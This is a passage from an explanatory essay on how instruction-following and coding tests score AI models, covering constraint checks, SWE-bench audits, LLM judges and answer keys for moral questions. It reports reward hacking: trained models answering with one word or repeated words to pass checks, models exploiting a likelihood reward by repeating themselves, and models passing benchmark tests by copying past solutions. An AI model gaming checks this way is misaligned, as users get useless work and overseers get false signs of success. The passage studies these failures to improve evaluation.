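Yoon and colleagues report average ratings but don't count how many passing responses were useless. The closest figure is for prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, on which quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the models passed both times, so training worsened answers that already met their constraints.

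Some of the failures were extreme. One user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The trained model answered with the single word "config", which passes the test.

The ratings probably exaggerate the damage a little. The judges marked responses for depth and creativity, so short but adequate answers lost points. They also ignored the constraint, even though a user who set one would accept some loss of detail to have it met. But neither problem can explain why a response would be only one word long.

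A formula from probability theory shows what the program leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraints and y a response, then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The left side is the probability that y is the right response to the request and its constraints together. The first factor on the right represents whether y meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how plausible y is as an answer to the request alone, which the program doesn't check. In the tenant's case, 100 repetitions of "report" meet the constraints perfectly but are a very implausible answer to the request.

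Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this in one small model by estimating the second factor with an untrained copy of the model and adding it to the reward. Responses more than tripled in length, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Repeated phrases are very predictable, so the model exploited the new reward too, by repeating itself to get a high likelihood.

Their working version gives a bonus only if a response's likelihood falls between those of two reference answers from the untrained model, one written with the constraints and one without. It gives nothing to a response that is more likely than the answer written without constraints. This version kept quality at 4.6 but met fewer constraints than training on the program's result alone. It may have kept its quality partly by not meeting the hardest constraints.

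### Audits of a coding test

Software tests seem to be the best case for automatic scoring, because a program either works or doesn't. SWE-bench, a 2023 test of coding ability, uses real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the report and the code and must fix the problem. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

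OpenAI has audited this approach three times. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers judging each one. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The review excluded 68.3% of the problems.

These figures are high by design, because a flag from any one of the three developers was enough to exclude a problem. Each developer would have objected to the tests in only about 27% of cases if they had flagged problems independently of one another, but in 61% if they had always agreed. The published rate therefore doesn't show how much the developers agreed about which tests were unfair.

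In one of the excluded problems, the software ignored a setting. The hidden test required the fix to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so an agent could solve the reported problem and still fail the test.

OpenAI kept 500 problems that had passed the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 of these that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

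- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details the description never mentioned. One test needed a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. Even if all the other problems are sound, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that between 5% and 10% of all the problems are invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strictly reviewers judge.

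Some models still passed unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, its reasoning included an option that the description didn't require but the project added in a later release. This information seems to have come from its training data, so passing that test isn't evidence that the model can infer what a user wants from a request.

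OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a third audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the test's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents working with a human researcher identified 200 broken problems, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. The two groups also disagreed about what was wrong. The most common fault the engineers found was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. They found it in 9.4% of the problems, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

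*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of every problem in the benchmark, found that 15% to 24% were impossible to solve because of ambiguities or narrow tests. The auditor complains that such tests measure a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

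Rater agreement matters again in these audits. The hidden tests give the same verdict every time, but only people, or AI agents that people supervise, can decide whether that verdict is fair, and they disagree. They also have to judge intention, because the person who reported a fault wanted it fixed, while the hidden tests are based on how someone else chose to fix it.

### Instructions that code cannot check

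Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints real users set are not easy to check and that some of their own seem contrived. In the test that Purpura and colleagues built from business writing tasks, code could check 13 of the 21 constraints, and an LLM judge checked the other eight.

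A text can also pass a code check without serving the purpose of the constraint. Purpura and colleagues used a program to score whether a text used positive language, such as "opportunity" in place of "problem". All the models they tested met this constraint at least 99.5% of the time. The landlord might well pass by calling the rent increase an opportunity, even though the tenant wouldn't find the news any more positive.

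For the remaining eight constraints, the LLM judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

Combining code checks with an LLM judge seems to work better than using either alone. *VerIF* (2025) used both to reward a model in training, and the model scored 84.5% on IFEval. It scored 76.2% when trained without the code checks and 74.7% when trained without the LLM judge. On CFBench, which has a broader range of constraints, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the code checks made almost no difference.

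But an LLM judge can look more accurate than it is. Lee and colleagues designed MCJudgeBench to test such judges against people's labels of whether each requirement was met, partly met or not met. People labeled 555 of the 653 requirements as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the three labels' F1 scores, so the rare failures count as much as the common successes.

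| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Requirements whose label changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.858 | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.44 | 35.4% |

The row for the judge that always answers "yes" is calculated from the published label counts. Only three of the eleven set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested were more accurate than that judge, and the best beat it by less than one percentage point. The tested judges' higher macro-F1 shows that they detected some failures, but they most often marked partly met requirements as fully met. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best macro-F1, was less accurate overall than always answering "yes".

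A developer who uses a judge for oversight mainly needs it to find failures. The responses in this test came from a small model that made a fair number of mistakes. Stronger models fail less often, so accuracy would be an even worse measure of whether a judge can catch their mistakes.

The last column shows that LLM judges are also less consistent than programs. A program always gives the same verdict on the same response, but every LLM judge gave different verdicts on some requirements when asked five times with a setting that allows random variation. Changing only the order or layout of the judge's instructions also altered 3% to 11% of the labels.

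### An answer key for a moral question

Code can score ethics tests if someone first turns a value into a rule about text. IFEval already checks for forbidden words, and a developer could supply a list of slurs. A housing association could require every letter about a rent increase to include a set sentence on the tenant's right to challenge it. A program could then search for that sentence and would fail any letter without it, such as the landlord's email, on every run.

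These checks have the same weakness as the bullet-point check. A check for slurs would fail a history lesson that quotes one and pass a cruel insult made of ordinary words. A landlord could include the required sentence and then falsely add that tenants who challenge an increase always lose. The Balagopalan study also suggests that scoring with narrow factual checks will flag more violations than people would if asked directly.

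A program needs an answer key to score questions that can't be settled by a rule about text. For example, a test could ask a model whether it is acceptable to leave the tenant's right out of the email, and a program could compare its answer with the key. The cultural norms test that Singh and colleagues examined is similar. This scoring is as reliable as counting words, but what a score means depends on where the key came from.

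If the key records a panel's majority view, its answer to a close question can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 55% of the public think the omission is acceptable. About 16% of randomly chosen 101-person panels would have a majority who disagreed, and the key would then mark the public's majority answer wrong.

An answer key based on expert opinion may contradict the public. In the DICES data, a model that matched the safety experts perfectly would score only 66% against a key based on the crowd's majority. A test designer could avoid these disputes by keeping only questions that nearly everyone agrees on, but the test would then leave out the hard ethical cases, much as instruction tests built from hand-picked pairs leave out unclear requests.

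An answer key could instead record the split, for example that 55% find the omission acceptable. Panels as large as the one in DICES can measure these percentages well, but a test with this key measures how well a model predicts public opinion, and a model could do that perfectly and still write whatever the landlord asked for.

An advantage of testing instructions is that the person who gave the instruction can settle whether the score is right. If a program passes 100 repetitions of "report", the tenant who wanted a summary can say that the check was wrong. When an answer to a moral question doesn't match the key, no single person has the standing to say which of the two is mistaken. The designers of these instruction tests rarely use this advantage, though. IFEval's synthetic prompts have no real user behind them, and SWE-bench's auditors used the written report to work out what each person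 had wanted.
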